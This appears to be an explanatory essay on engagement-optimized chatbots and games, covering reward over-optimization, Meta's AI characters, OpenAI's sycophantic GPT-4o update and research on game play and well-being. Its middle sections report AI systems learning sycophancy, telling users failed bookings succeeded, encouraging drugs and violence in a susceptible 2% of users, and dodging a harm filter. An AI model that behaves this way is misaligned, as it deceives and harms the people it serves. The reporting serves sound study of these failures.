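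Larger reward models had a lower *β*, so quality fell more slowly. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, did not raise peak quality in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the training into *k* rounds adds *βd* ln *k* to the final quality.

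Later work supports the general pattern, even for training methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to measure how much extra data helps. They recorded the best true quality each model could achieve. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Their theory also implies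 that developers should increase optimization only slowly as they collect more data.

All three studies used an AI model to define true quality, so they measure the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They don't measure whether those labels reflect what people value. Collecting more heart reactions, for example, would not stop a reward model from favouring farewells.

### Over-optimization in a live product

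Meta has since reported a case with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's goal was to increase engagement. Trained annotators compared replies and chose the more engaging one, and the main reward model learned from their choices. Meta kept adding new data between versions. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

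Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When the public tried version 12, use among people who chatted at all fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

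This resembles the right-hand side of the curve, except that the quality that fell was engagement. Meta's limit therefore protects engagement, so a version that people used more but later regretted using could pass all of these tests.

### Combining several signals

If a single signal is easy to exploit, a developer can combine many. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. The researchers' model predicts 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agree, report an insight, leave or return within a few days. Before testing on people, the researchers tried different rewards on simulated users and used another model to predict whether those users would come back.

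Rewarding predicted return visits alone achieved less than half the gain in predicted retention that a mixture of 26 signals did. A visit several days later provides little information about which reply was better. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, but it made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users instead of being honest or useful. Rewards of this kind also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and disclose less. Rewarding long messages from users drew out distress and rumination.

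Retention was nearly the same for the sycophantic chatbot and the one trained on the mixture, but the other signals differed. In the simulations, the mixture increased positive feelings and left distress about the same. In a live A/B test, a chatbot trained on the mixture improved long-term retention and increased signs of progress, such as users reporting insights.

Even the mixture was safe only under some training methods. When Zhu and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning, replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Another method scored high on predicted retention, but its replies had collapsed into a repeated filler token, which was apparent only from reading the conversations.

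Replacing users' reactions with written criteria does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* reports that training can make a model more inclined to agree with users when an AI judge's rubric treats support or courtesy as validation and deference.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

A chatbot can also behave well with most people and badly with a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose four settings where they expected trouble: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

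The chatbot began giving harmful replies within a few rounds of training, even though it had already been through safety training. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval.

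The researchers then set up the therapy users so that only some would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% would, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A made-up example shows why the average rating favours this. Suppose ordinary users approve of 90% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones, while the susceptible 2% approve of 20% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones:

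| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 88.6% |
| Harmful to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful only to susceptible users | 90.0% |

Targeting scores highest. An A/B test would show a gain of 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement for everyone.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was mixing standard safety data into the training data. Even when it made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

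The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter caught the obvious lies, and the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations. But the filter missed subtler replies that earned the same approval, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

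These results show that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would with real people. The users were simulated, and the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the targeting persisted when the researchers removed these hints, and harmful behaviour also emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Real conversations contain plenty of information about the user, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more.

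### What OpenAI says about the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

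The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

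OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and has since called that the wrong decision.

### What the New York Times reported

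In its account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say that return visits influenced the decision. That detail comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested them on users. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

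The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH. One member told the newspaper that HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI later restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

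Neither account says that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on return visits. If the employees are right, the company trained on ratings and then used return visits to help choose between finished versions. Choosing between a few versions is much weaker optimization than training on return visits, but it can still favour flattery if some versions flatter more than others. The ratings and return visits also came from the same users over a short period, so return visits were a poor check on the ratings.

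OpenAI told the newspaper that it aims for "healthy engagement", and that it looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return rates are often a reasonable sign of usefulness, but they can miss a small group of users who are doing badly. In a sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after August 2025, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. This does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but what happened to them would barely affect the average return rates compared in an A/B test.

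The pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to four employees who saw the message. That version was based on GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August and was less validating. Some users had complained that it was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend.

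## Does a wish for more show that people benefit?

The ChatGPT users who felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o wanted more of it. It may have been good for them, or they may only have grown attached to it. A developer who rewards engagement assumes that people benefit from what they use or want more of. Researchers have tested this assumption in games by comparing companies' records of play with players' well-being, and in chatbots by giving people warmer or colder versions for a month.

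### Matching play records to surveys

Many studies of gaming and well-being have asked people how much they play, which people estimate badly. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, used companies' records instead. Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America emailed adult players of two games, Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and Animal Crossing: New Horizons, and supplied the playing times of those who answered. The players rated how often they had experienced six pleasant and six unpleasant feelings in the past two weeks. The researchers then subtracted the average rating for the unpleasant feelings from that for the pleasant ones.

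People who played more felt slightly better. Playing ten more hours over the two weeks was associated with well-being that was 0.10 standard deviations (SD) higher in Plants vs. Zombies and 0.06 SD higher in Animal Crossing. Playing time explained about 1% of the variation in well-being. By one estimate, a difference in well-being must reach half an SD for people to feel it. At the Animal Crossing rate, that would correspond to about 80 more hours of play in two weeks.

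Only 518 of the 250,000 players Electronic Arts invited finished the survey (0.21%), and only 6,011 of the 342,825 Nintendo invited responded (1.75%). Someone who has lost a job because of gaming may be less willing than a contented player to fill in a game company's questionnaire. A single survey also can't show whether playing improves people's mood, cheerful people play more, or people with money have both better health and more consoles.

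In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks and surveyed them up to three times. They tested whether people who had played more than usual in one fortnight felt better or worse than usual in the next. Comparing players with themselves removes the influence of fixed differences between people, such as income, but not of things that change from week to week, such as free time.

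One more hour of play a day changed players' feelings by an estimated +0.03 points on a 13-point scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and their life satisfaction by −0.04 points on an 11-point scale (−0.15 to 0.09). The researchers put the smallest noticeable change in feelings at 0.26 points, so an average player would need to play roughly ten more hours a day to notice a difference in feelings. Feeling better or worse also didn't lead people to play noticeably more or less.

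The response rates were again at most 3%, and many people dropped out between surveys. Those who dropped out were younger, less satisfied with their lives and more likely to play for reasons other than interest or enjoyment. The estimated effect of play depended partly on what Vuorre and colleagues assumed about the missing players. It became positive when they assumed that these players felt worse than the available data predicted, and negative when they assumed that they felt better.

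### A lottery for game consoles

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 were so scarce in Japan that shops held lotteries to decide who could buy one. Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, treated the lotteries as a natural experiment, in which chance divides people into groups much as a researcher would. They collected 97,602 survey responses from people aged 10 to 69, including 8,192 from people who had entered a lottery.

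Winners played about half an hour more per day than losers. Winning a Switch reduced psychological distress by 0.18 SD, and winning a PlayStation 5 reduced it by 0.08 SD. PlayStation winners were also more satisfied with their lives, by 0.15 SD.

Winning is not the same as owning a console, because some people who lost a lottery had one anyway. To estimate the effect of ownership, the researchers used a method that in its simplest form is

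$$\text{effect of owning} = \frac{\text{difference in well-being between winners and losers}}{\text{difference in ownership between winners and losers}}$$

If winning makes people 30 percentage points more likely to own a Switch, for example, an effect of 0.18 SD from winning implies an effect of 0.60 SD from owning one. Egami and colleagues estimated that owning a console had an effect of 0.60 SD for the Switch and 0.12 SD for the PlayStation 5.

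The same method suggests that each extra hour of daily play improved mental health by 0.20 SD, but the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.40. The estimate also assumes that winning affected people only through the hours they played, when winners might simply have been happy to get a scarce console. The researchers trust their ownership figures more than their figures for hours.

The study also shows that correlations can mislead. When Egami and colleagues ignored the lotteries and compared people who gamed more with people who gamed less, two of their five estimates linked gaming to more distress. People may play more to cope with a bad day, which would make gaming look harmful even where it helps.

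The Switch helped younger people and non-gamers most, while the PlayStation 5 did more for committed gamers and less for adolescents. Playing for more than three hours a day brought smaller gains than playing for less. The pandemic probably made the effects larger, since people were more distressed and had fewer other things to do. The researchers also lacked separate data for each draw, so they could only partly correct for the better odds of people who entered more lotteries.

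These gains do not necessarily conflict with the near-zero effects Vuorre and colleagues found. Egami and colleagues studied people who had just gained access to a console, while Vuorre and colleagues studied people who already owned a game and played it more in some weeks than in others. The first evenings with a new console may help someone stuck at home a lot, even if a regular player gains little from another hour. A system trained to maximize playing time often acts on regular players. EA's difficulty system, for example, got people who were already playing to play more rounds.

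### What newer records add

Records from one game miss everything else a person plays. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used records covering 150 Nintendo Switch games from 703 US adults recruited through a research website. People who had played more over the past two weeks did not clearly differ from people who played less in life satisfaction, mood, depressive symptoms or general well-being. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter, partly because just over half of the participants had not played any of these games in those two weeks.

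Ballou and colleagues found a much better predictor of well-being by asking players how far gaming supported or interfered with five areas of life, including work or study, social life and daily routines. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with well-being about 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale, regardless of how much the person played. Part of this association may arise because unhappy people judge their gaming more harshly, and nobody had previously validated the questions.

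The time of day also matters. In *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults*, Földes (2026) analysed 1,578 adult players in the UK and US. For every additional ten minutes they played on an average night between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., players were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to report poor sleep quality. But late-night players did not sleep noticeably less, feel sleepier by day or report lower well-being. They may have been too stimulated to sleep well, or may have blamed gaming for a bad night.

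How people play may also matter. In *Not all play is equal* (2026), players of Plants vs. Zombies who mainly explored reported greater well-being and enjoyment than those who played competitively. The study found no evidence that style changed the relationship between playing time and well-being, and happier people may prefer exploring. A reward based on total minutes would ignore both the style of play and the time of day.

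### Do people come back because the last session was good?

Even if extra play does little for a person's life as a whole, a quick return could still show that the last session went well. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All BANG, little buck* with data from 555 US players, part of a dataset of about 2,000 people described in *Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues). Each day for a month, participants rated how much their latest session had made them feel capable, connected to others and free to act as they wished. Records from Switch, Xbox and the PC games store Steam then showed whether they played in the next 24 hours.

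Players played again after about 52% of the surveys. When a session was one point more satisfying than usual on a seven-point scale, the odds of playing again were about 4% higher, which raised the probability by roughly one percentage point. That difference was too small to distinguish from no change. Results were similar for play within the next 6 or 12 hours and for the number of minutes played.

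Ballou and colleagues found a similar pattern in 101,602 sessions of PowerWash Simulator, a game about pressure-washing dirty objects. The game asked 8,969 players how they felt during play. According to the fitted model, if a player's satisfaction rose from 1 to 10 on a ten-point scale, the session would last about six minutes longer and the next would start 3.7 hours sooner. A player's ratings typically varied by less than one point from session to session, so the usual differences would be far smaller.

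Whether a player returns the next day can be a poor measure of how good today's session was. Many people play at a fixed time out of habit, or whenever they have a free evening. A very satisfying session may even leave someone content to do something else the next day.

Retention may still be useful for comparing games. A studio averages over thousands of players, so it can detect effects that one person's diary would not show. A better game may also keep people playing for months, even if enjoying one evening more does not bring them back sooner. The study also measured freedom, competence and connection, which overlap with fun but differ from it. Its participants were keen players with established routines.

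### Why an average near zero can hide benefit and harm

If playing affects people differently, the average effect is the sum of each group's effect multiplied by its share of players. Suppose one more hour a day lowers the feelings score by a full point for 2% of players, about the share who may have gaming disorder, and does nothing for anyone else:

$$0.02 \times (-1) + 0.98 \times 0 = -0.02$$

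An average of −0.02 is well within the interval Vuorre and colleagues reported, although the loss to those players would be almost four times the smallest change a person notices. Larger groups could also be affected without changing the average. If 30% of players gain 0.3 points, 10% lose 0.9 and the rest stay the same, the average change is zero. The data do not show that either split exists, and Vuorre and colleagues expect effects to differ between games as well.

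People can enjoy an extra hour of play even if it has no effect on their well-being, because that hour replaces another activity. If someone would otherwise have watched a film they enjoyed equally, their well-being stays the same. In the 2026 diaries, participants said in 40% of cases that their latest session had replaced something like sleep, exercise, work or time with other people. On those days they felt that their needs were less well met in life generally, but only by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Participants had to guess what they would have done instead, so their answers could miss gradual losses.

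People's reasons for playing are a better guide to who benefits than the hours they play. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something out of interest or enjoyment, and extrinsic when they do it for a reward or because they feel pressure. Vuorre and colleagues estimated that for each one-point rise in a player's intrinsic motivation on a seven-point scale, feelings improved by 0.10 points and life satisfaction by 0.18 points over the following two weeks. The improvement in feelings was too small for most people to notice. The estimates for extrinsic motivation were negative, at −0.09 and −0.11, but their uncertainty intervals included zero.

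Johannes and colleagues had also found that players who felt more autonomy and connection reported higher well-being, while extrinsically motivated players reported lower well-being. But motivation did not change the relationship between hours and well-being, so there is no evidence that an extra hour helps people who play for enjoyment and harms people who feel they have to. The measure of extrinsic motivation is also broad. It includes playing "to escape", which could describe a relaxing evening as well as a compulsion.

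A daily streak and a better level can both make people play more, but the streak does it by giving them an extrinsic reason to play. So in these data, only the better level has a plausible link to well-being.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

None of these studies gave players different versions of the same game. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a chatbot, varying how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

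They used Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that made replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, emotion, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the steering vector, the adjusted state is

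$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The researchers set the multiplier *λ* at five levels from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to 1, which made it extremely warm. At 0, the model behaved as usual. A user could not override this adjustment as easily as a written instruction to be friendly or formal.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later. Each trial randomly assigned people to a version, to a topic (personal matters or UK politics), and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations.

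The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial. The first six rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
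| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD, not significant |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People were tiring of warmth and getting used to the cold versions, which had seemed dull at first. They still found the warm versions more engaging in the last session.

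Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points per week across all versions, and faster for warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. In a close friendship, attachment might deepen because two people come to understand each other better, but here the feeling of being understood declined over the month, again faster for warmer versions.

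The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did so, and the odds were roughly twice as high as in the single-conversation trial. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. The warm and cold versions did not differ clearly in how many people said goodbye.

### Wanting more and liking less

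Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. They treated separation distress as a measure of wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as a measure of liking, and sorted people by how both changed during the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

A reward based on wanting would give the wrong result for the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. But liking and wanting still tended to move together. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would have wanted it more and liked it less. An increase in wanting is therefore some evidence of an increase in liking, though it would have been misleading for about a third of the people whose wanting rose.

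Warmth made the mismatch between wanting and liking more common. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want it more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one. These estimates treat sadness at the end of a conversation as wanting, but some of that sadness may be an ordinary reaction to the end of a pleasant routine.

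The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this advantage faded. After a month, emotional health, measured by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, was the same in both groups (interval for the difference: −0.05 to 0.05 SD). A few minutes of conversation a day may be too little to change this measure, and changes to social media feeds rarely change it either. The finding doesn't suggest that the average user was harmed, but people's stronger wish for AI companionship came with no detectable improvement in their emotional health.

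The choice of topic produced a similar mismatch. People who discussed personal matters came to rely on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 SD) at the end of the month. It was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics did somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

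### Moderate warmth had the strongest effect

More warmth was not always more appealing. People found the chatbot most engaging at a *λ* of 0.5, and liked it less at 1. To capture this, the researchers fitted curves of the form

$$y = a + b\lambda + c\lambda^2 + d\lambda^3$$

With made-up values of 6 for *b*, −2 for *c* and −4 for *d*, appeal relative to the ordinary chatbot would be:

| *λ* | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
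|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | −4 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A little extra warmth helps, but the benefit disappears at the highest setting. The replies remained coherent at every setting, so people were probably reacting to the warmth itself. Kirk and colleagues suggest that gushing emotion or claims of human experiences feel wrong coming from a machine.

Users dislike excessive warmth, which limits how far a developer can push it. In this respect, these chatbots differ from an addictive drug whose pull usually grows with the dose. But attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked at 0.5, so a developer who tuned warmth only to make conversations more engaging would unintentionally choose the setting that made people most attached. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at a warmth of about 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer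 since 2023.

### What first-session ratings miss

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between single replies or short conversations. In this trial, a developer relying on first-session ratings would have seen the warm versions 11 points ahead, nearly three times their lead after a month. The developer would have correctly identified the more engaging version but greatly overestimated its advantage. That matters when weighing warmth against something else. If a plainer style made answers 6 points better on another equally important quality, the developer would choose the warm style based on first-session ratings, even though the plainer style would come out ahead using last-session ratings.

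Collecting more first-session ratings would not correct this, and neither would asking users whether they want to come back. People who used the warm versions had a stronger wish for AI companionship at the end of the month, when those versions' advantage in engagingness was smallest. A reward based on that wish would have kept favouring warmth as its appeal declined.

### How far the chatbot results apply to games

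The results apply most directly to games with AI characters who chat with the player, remember a shared adventure and seem sorry when it ends. A studio that chose a character's personality based on players' reactions to the first scene could overestimate how much they would enjoy the character in the twentieth scene.

They apply less well to a puzzle game, which does not offer friendship. Players can also tire of a puzzle for reasons unrelated to attachment, such as having learned all its tricks. But first impressions could mislead a studio there too. A spectacular explosion after every match may delight people for an evening but irritate them within a month, while they may come to like a plain game with deep rules more over time, as happened with the colder chatbots. A level generator has the advantage that it can offer players something new, whereas the warmth of the chatbots in the trial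 stayed fixed for the whole month.

The trial also did not measure whether people would have come back on their own, because the researchers scheduled a conversation every weekday. People reported their wish for future companionship on a survey, and the game diaries suggest that how people feel about an activity may be only weakly related to when they next do it. Streaks and daily prizes also bring players back, so a game's return rate may be an even less direct measure of enjoyment than the survey answers Kirk and colleagues collected.

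## What can be measured instead of engagement?

Return visits depend both on how much people like a game and on how well its streaks and prizes bring them back. To separate the two, a studio has to collect data other than usage. It can ask players how they feel during a session, how they judge it a few days later, or how their lives are going over several weeks. It can also let them choose in advance how much they want to play. The answers may conflict, since someone who plays until 3 a.m. can report great enjoyment during the session but regret it the next morning.

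### During play

The quickest measure is to ask players a question during the game. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes a research edition of PowerWash Simulator that academics developed with FuturLab, the game's studio. Players saw one question at a time, at most six an hour and at least five minutes apart, and could answer with a slider or skip the question. Over 222 days, 11,080 participants gave about 726,000 answers.

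One question measured fun directly by having players rate the statement "I was enjoying playing Powerwash Simulator just now" from "Not at all" to "As much as possible". Another measured mood by asking "How are you feeling right now?" Answers to the mood question can also reflect a bad day at work, so they are less informative about the game. But players can answer it before they start playing, and the game showed it at a random 10% of logins to provide a baseline.

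*Affective Uplift During Video Game Play* (Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues, 2024) compared players' mood at the start of a session with their mood during play, using 162,325 reports from 8,695 players. On a scale from 0 to 1, average mood rose by 0.034, from 0.749 to 0.783. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 minutes, after which mood stayed roughly level. People can notice a change of about 0.02 on a related scale, so the average rise was probably just large enough to feel.

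Players also differed from one another. The researchers' model assumes that players' typical changes in mood follow a bell curve with an average of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.058. The share of players whose mood usually rises is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.034}{0.058}\right) \approx 72\%$$

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. By the same calculation, mood would rise by at least 0.02 for about 60% of players and fall by at least 0.02 for about 18%. A studio that looked only at the average would miss the second group.

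The study had no comparison group, so the rise in mood may come from starting any kind of break. Mood improved most when players began in a low mood, but some of that is expected by chance, because people who report an unusually bad mood tend to report a more typical one next time. Players who stop enjoying themselves may also leave before the next question appears. Everyone in the study had bought the game and volunteered for the research edition, so they probably liked it more than most people would.

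A studio can get a comparison group by asking the questions in an A/B test. The questions are inexpensive to ask. PowerWash Simulator rewarded players with a decorative item for every 12 answers, up to five items. The main drawback is the interruption, since players lost control of their character while a question was on screen. Players may tolerate this while washing a virtual skate park, but it would ruin a car race.

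### Just after play

A questionnaire at the end of a session can cover more topics without interrupting it. The Player Experience Inventory (PXI) has 30 questions, three for each of ten qualities. Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues developed it in *Development and validation of the player experience inventory*, starting from 124 existing scales, consulting 64 experts and testing the questions on 529 people. They thought existing questionnaires concentrated on feelings and gave designers too little to act on, and experts from the games industry criticized their first draft for the same reason. The PXI therefore covers how players experience five features of the design, including the controls and the clarity of the goals, and five resulting feelings, such as mastery and curiosity. If players report low mastery and unclear goals, a designer can start by examining the goals.

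Other questionnaires build on self-determination theory, which holds that people have a basic psychological need to feel that they act by choice (autonomy), that they are effective (competence), and that they are connected to and valued by others (relatedness). According to the theory, activities that satisfy these three needs are more enjoyable and better for people.

Older scales for games measure only how well a game satisfies players' basic needs. But a game can also frustrate those needs by making players feel coerced, incapable or excluded. *The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS)* (Ballou, Denisova and colleagues, 2023) measures satisfaction and frustration separately because a player can experience both. For example, someone may love choosing how to solve each puzzle and still feel forced to log in every day.

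| | PXI | BANGS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 questions | 18 questions |
| Sample statement | "I felt I was good at playing this game" | "I felt forced to take certain actions" |
| People in the validation studies | 529 | 1,246 |
| Most useful for | Finding which part of a design to change | Finding out whether players feel pressured, incapable or excluded |
| Leaves out | Social interaction and story | Controls, goals, looks and sound |

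Both scales have weaknesses. *Independent Validation of the Player Experience Inventory* (Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues) generally supported the PXI but found problems with its questions about immersion. In BANGS, the questions about frustrated autonomy are the weakest, although they matter most for detecting compulsion. When people described one game over time, their answers about boring actions and about wishing to do something else fitted poorly with the rest of the scale. The statement about feeling forced fitted better.

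There is also a dispute about what BANGS scores predict. According to the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Needs in Games (BANG)*, later research has shown that the scale lacks predictive validity, meaning it does not predict the outcomes it should, and the center no longer recommends it. In the month-long diary study described earlier, Ballou and colleagues used a shortened version and found that it barely predicted whether people played again. That is a problem for a theory of why people play, but less of one for a measure meant to replace engagement, because if the scores predicted return visits perfectly, the studio could just count return visits.

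A failure to predict well-being would be more serious. In the same study, when a session satisfied players' needs one point more than usual on a seven-point scale, they rated their needs in life generally as 0.24 points better met. This is encouraging, but players gave both answers in the same survey, and a good mood could have raised both.

Shorter questionnaires are easier to repeat but noisier. Suppose a share *r* of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between players, and the rest is noise. For the average of *k* similar questions, that share rises to

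$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

*An Investigation of the Test-Retest Reliability of the miniPXI* (Haider, Wallner and colleagues, 2024) used four games and 100 participants to examine how consistently people answer a shortened Player Experience Inventory (PXI) when they repeat it. A studio comparing two versions of a game across thousands of players can usually accept a noisy question, because the noise averages out. A studio that adapts the game to each player can tolerate much less noise. Averaging several similar questions helps. If the test-retest correlation is 0.5 for one question, it is 0.75 for the average of three.

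Neither questionnaire replaces asking people whether they had fun, because a game can have clear goals, good controls and a suitable level of challenge and still be dull. Vanden Abeele and colleagues dropped enjoyment from the PXI's ten qualities and asked about it separately when validating the scale.

### Days later

A studio can measure endorsement on reflection, a person's later judgement that the time was well spent. It has to ask about this later because questions asked during a session or right after it can't detect regret that sets in the next morning. A game could pick one of last week's sessions at random, show the player when it started and ended, and ask: "Are you glad you spent that time playing?" It could then ask when they would have liked to stop. Choosing the session at random matters because people otherwise tend to recall their best and worst evenings.

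Endorsement is most useful alongside a rating from the session itself:

| | Glad afterwards | Not glad afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Enjoyed at the time** | A good evening | Playing until 3 a.m. before an exam |
| **Did not enjoy at the time** | Dreary practice that made someone better at chess | Logging in to protect a streak |

These questions are easy to send, but many people ignore them. In the studies of playing time, game companies emailed surveys to players, and at most about 3% responded. People who resent a game may be especially unlikely to help its developer, so the survey may understate regret.

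Regret also depends on things outside the session. A player who stays up late before an exam may regret it only if they fail. To validate the question, a studio could ask about the same session again a week later and check whether most answers stay the same. It could also test whether players who report regret are more likely to set themselves limits afterwards.

The studio should also ask some people who didn't play whether they wish they had. If it asks only people who played, it can learn that they played too much but not that they played too little.

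### Weeks later

Some harms, such as lost sleep or neglected friendships, build up slowly. Researchers can look for them with a well-being panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. In the diary study by Ballou and colleagues, for example, players also reported each day on their life in general, including whether they had been able to do things they really wanted to do.

Repeated surveys are expensive compared with a question in a game. Participants received £0.80 for each four-minute survey and could earn about £41 in total, including other payments. Of the 1,208 eligible people who completed at least one survey, 555 completed at least half of them. People who stay in such a panel may have steadier lives than those who leave, so the results could miss the people who are struggling most.

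Players also felt that their needs were less well met when gaming had replaced work or sleep, but they tended to feel better when it had replaced time with other people. The second result is surprising. It may mean that some people were glad to get out of social plans, so it would be a mistake to count every hour away from friends as a harm.

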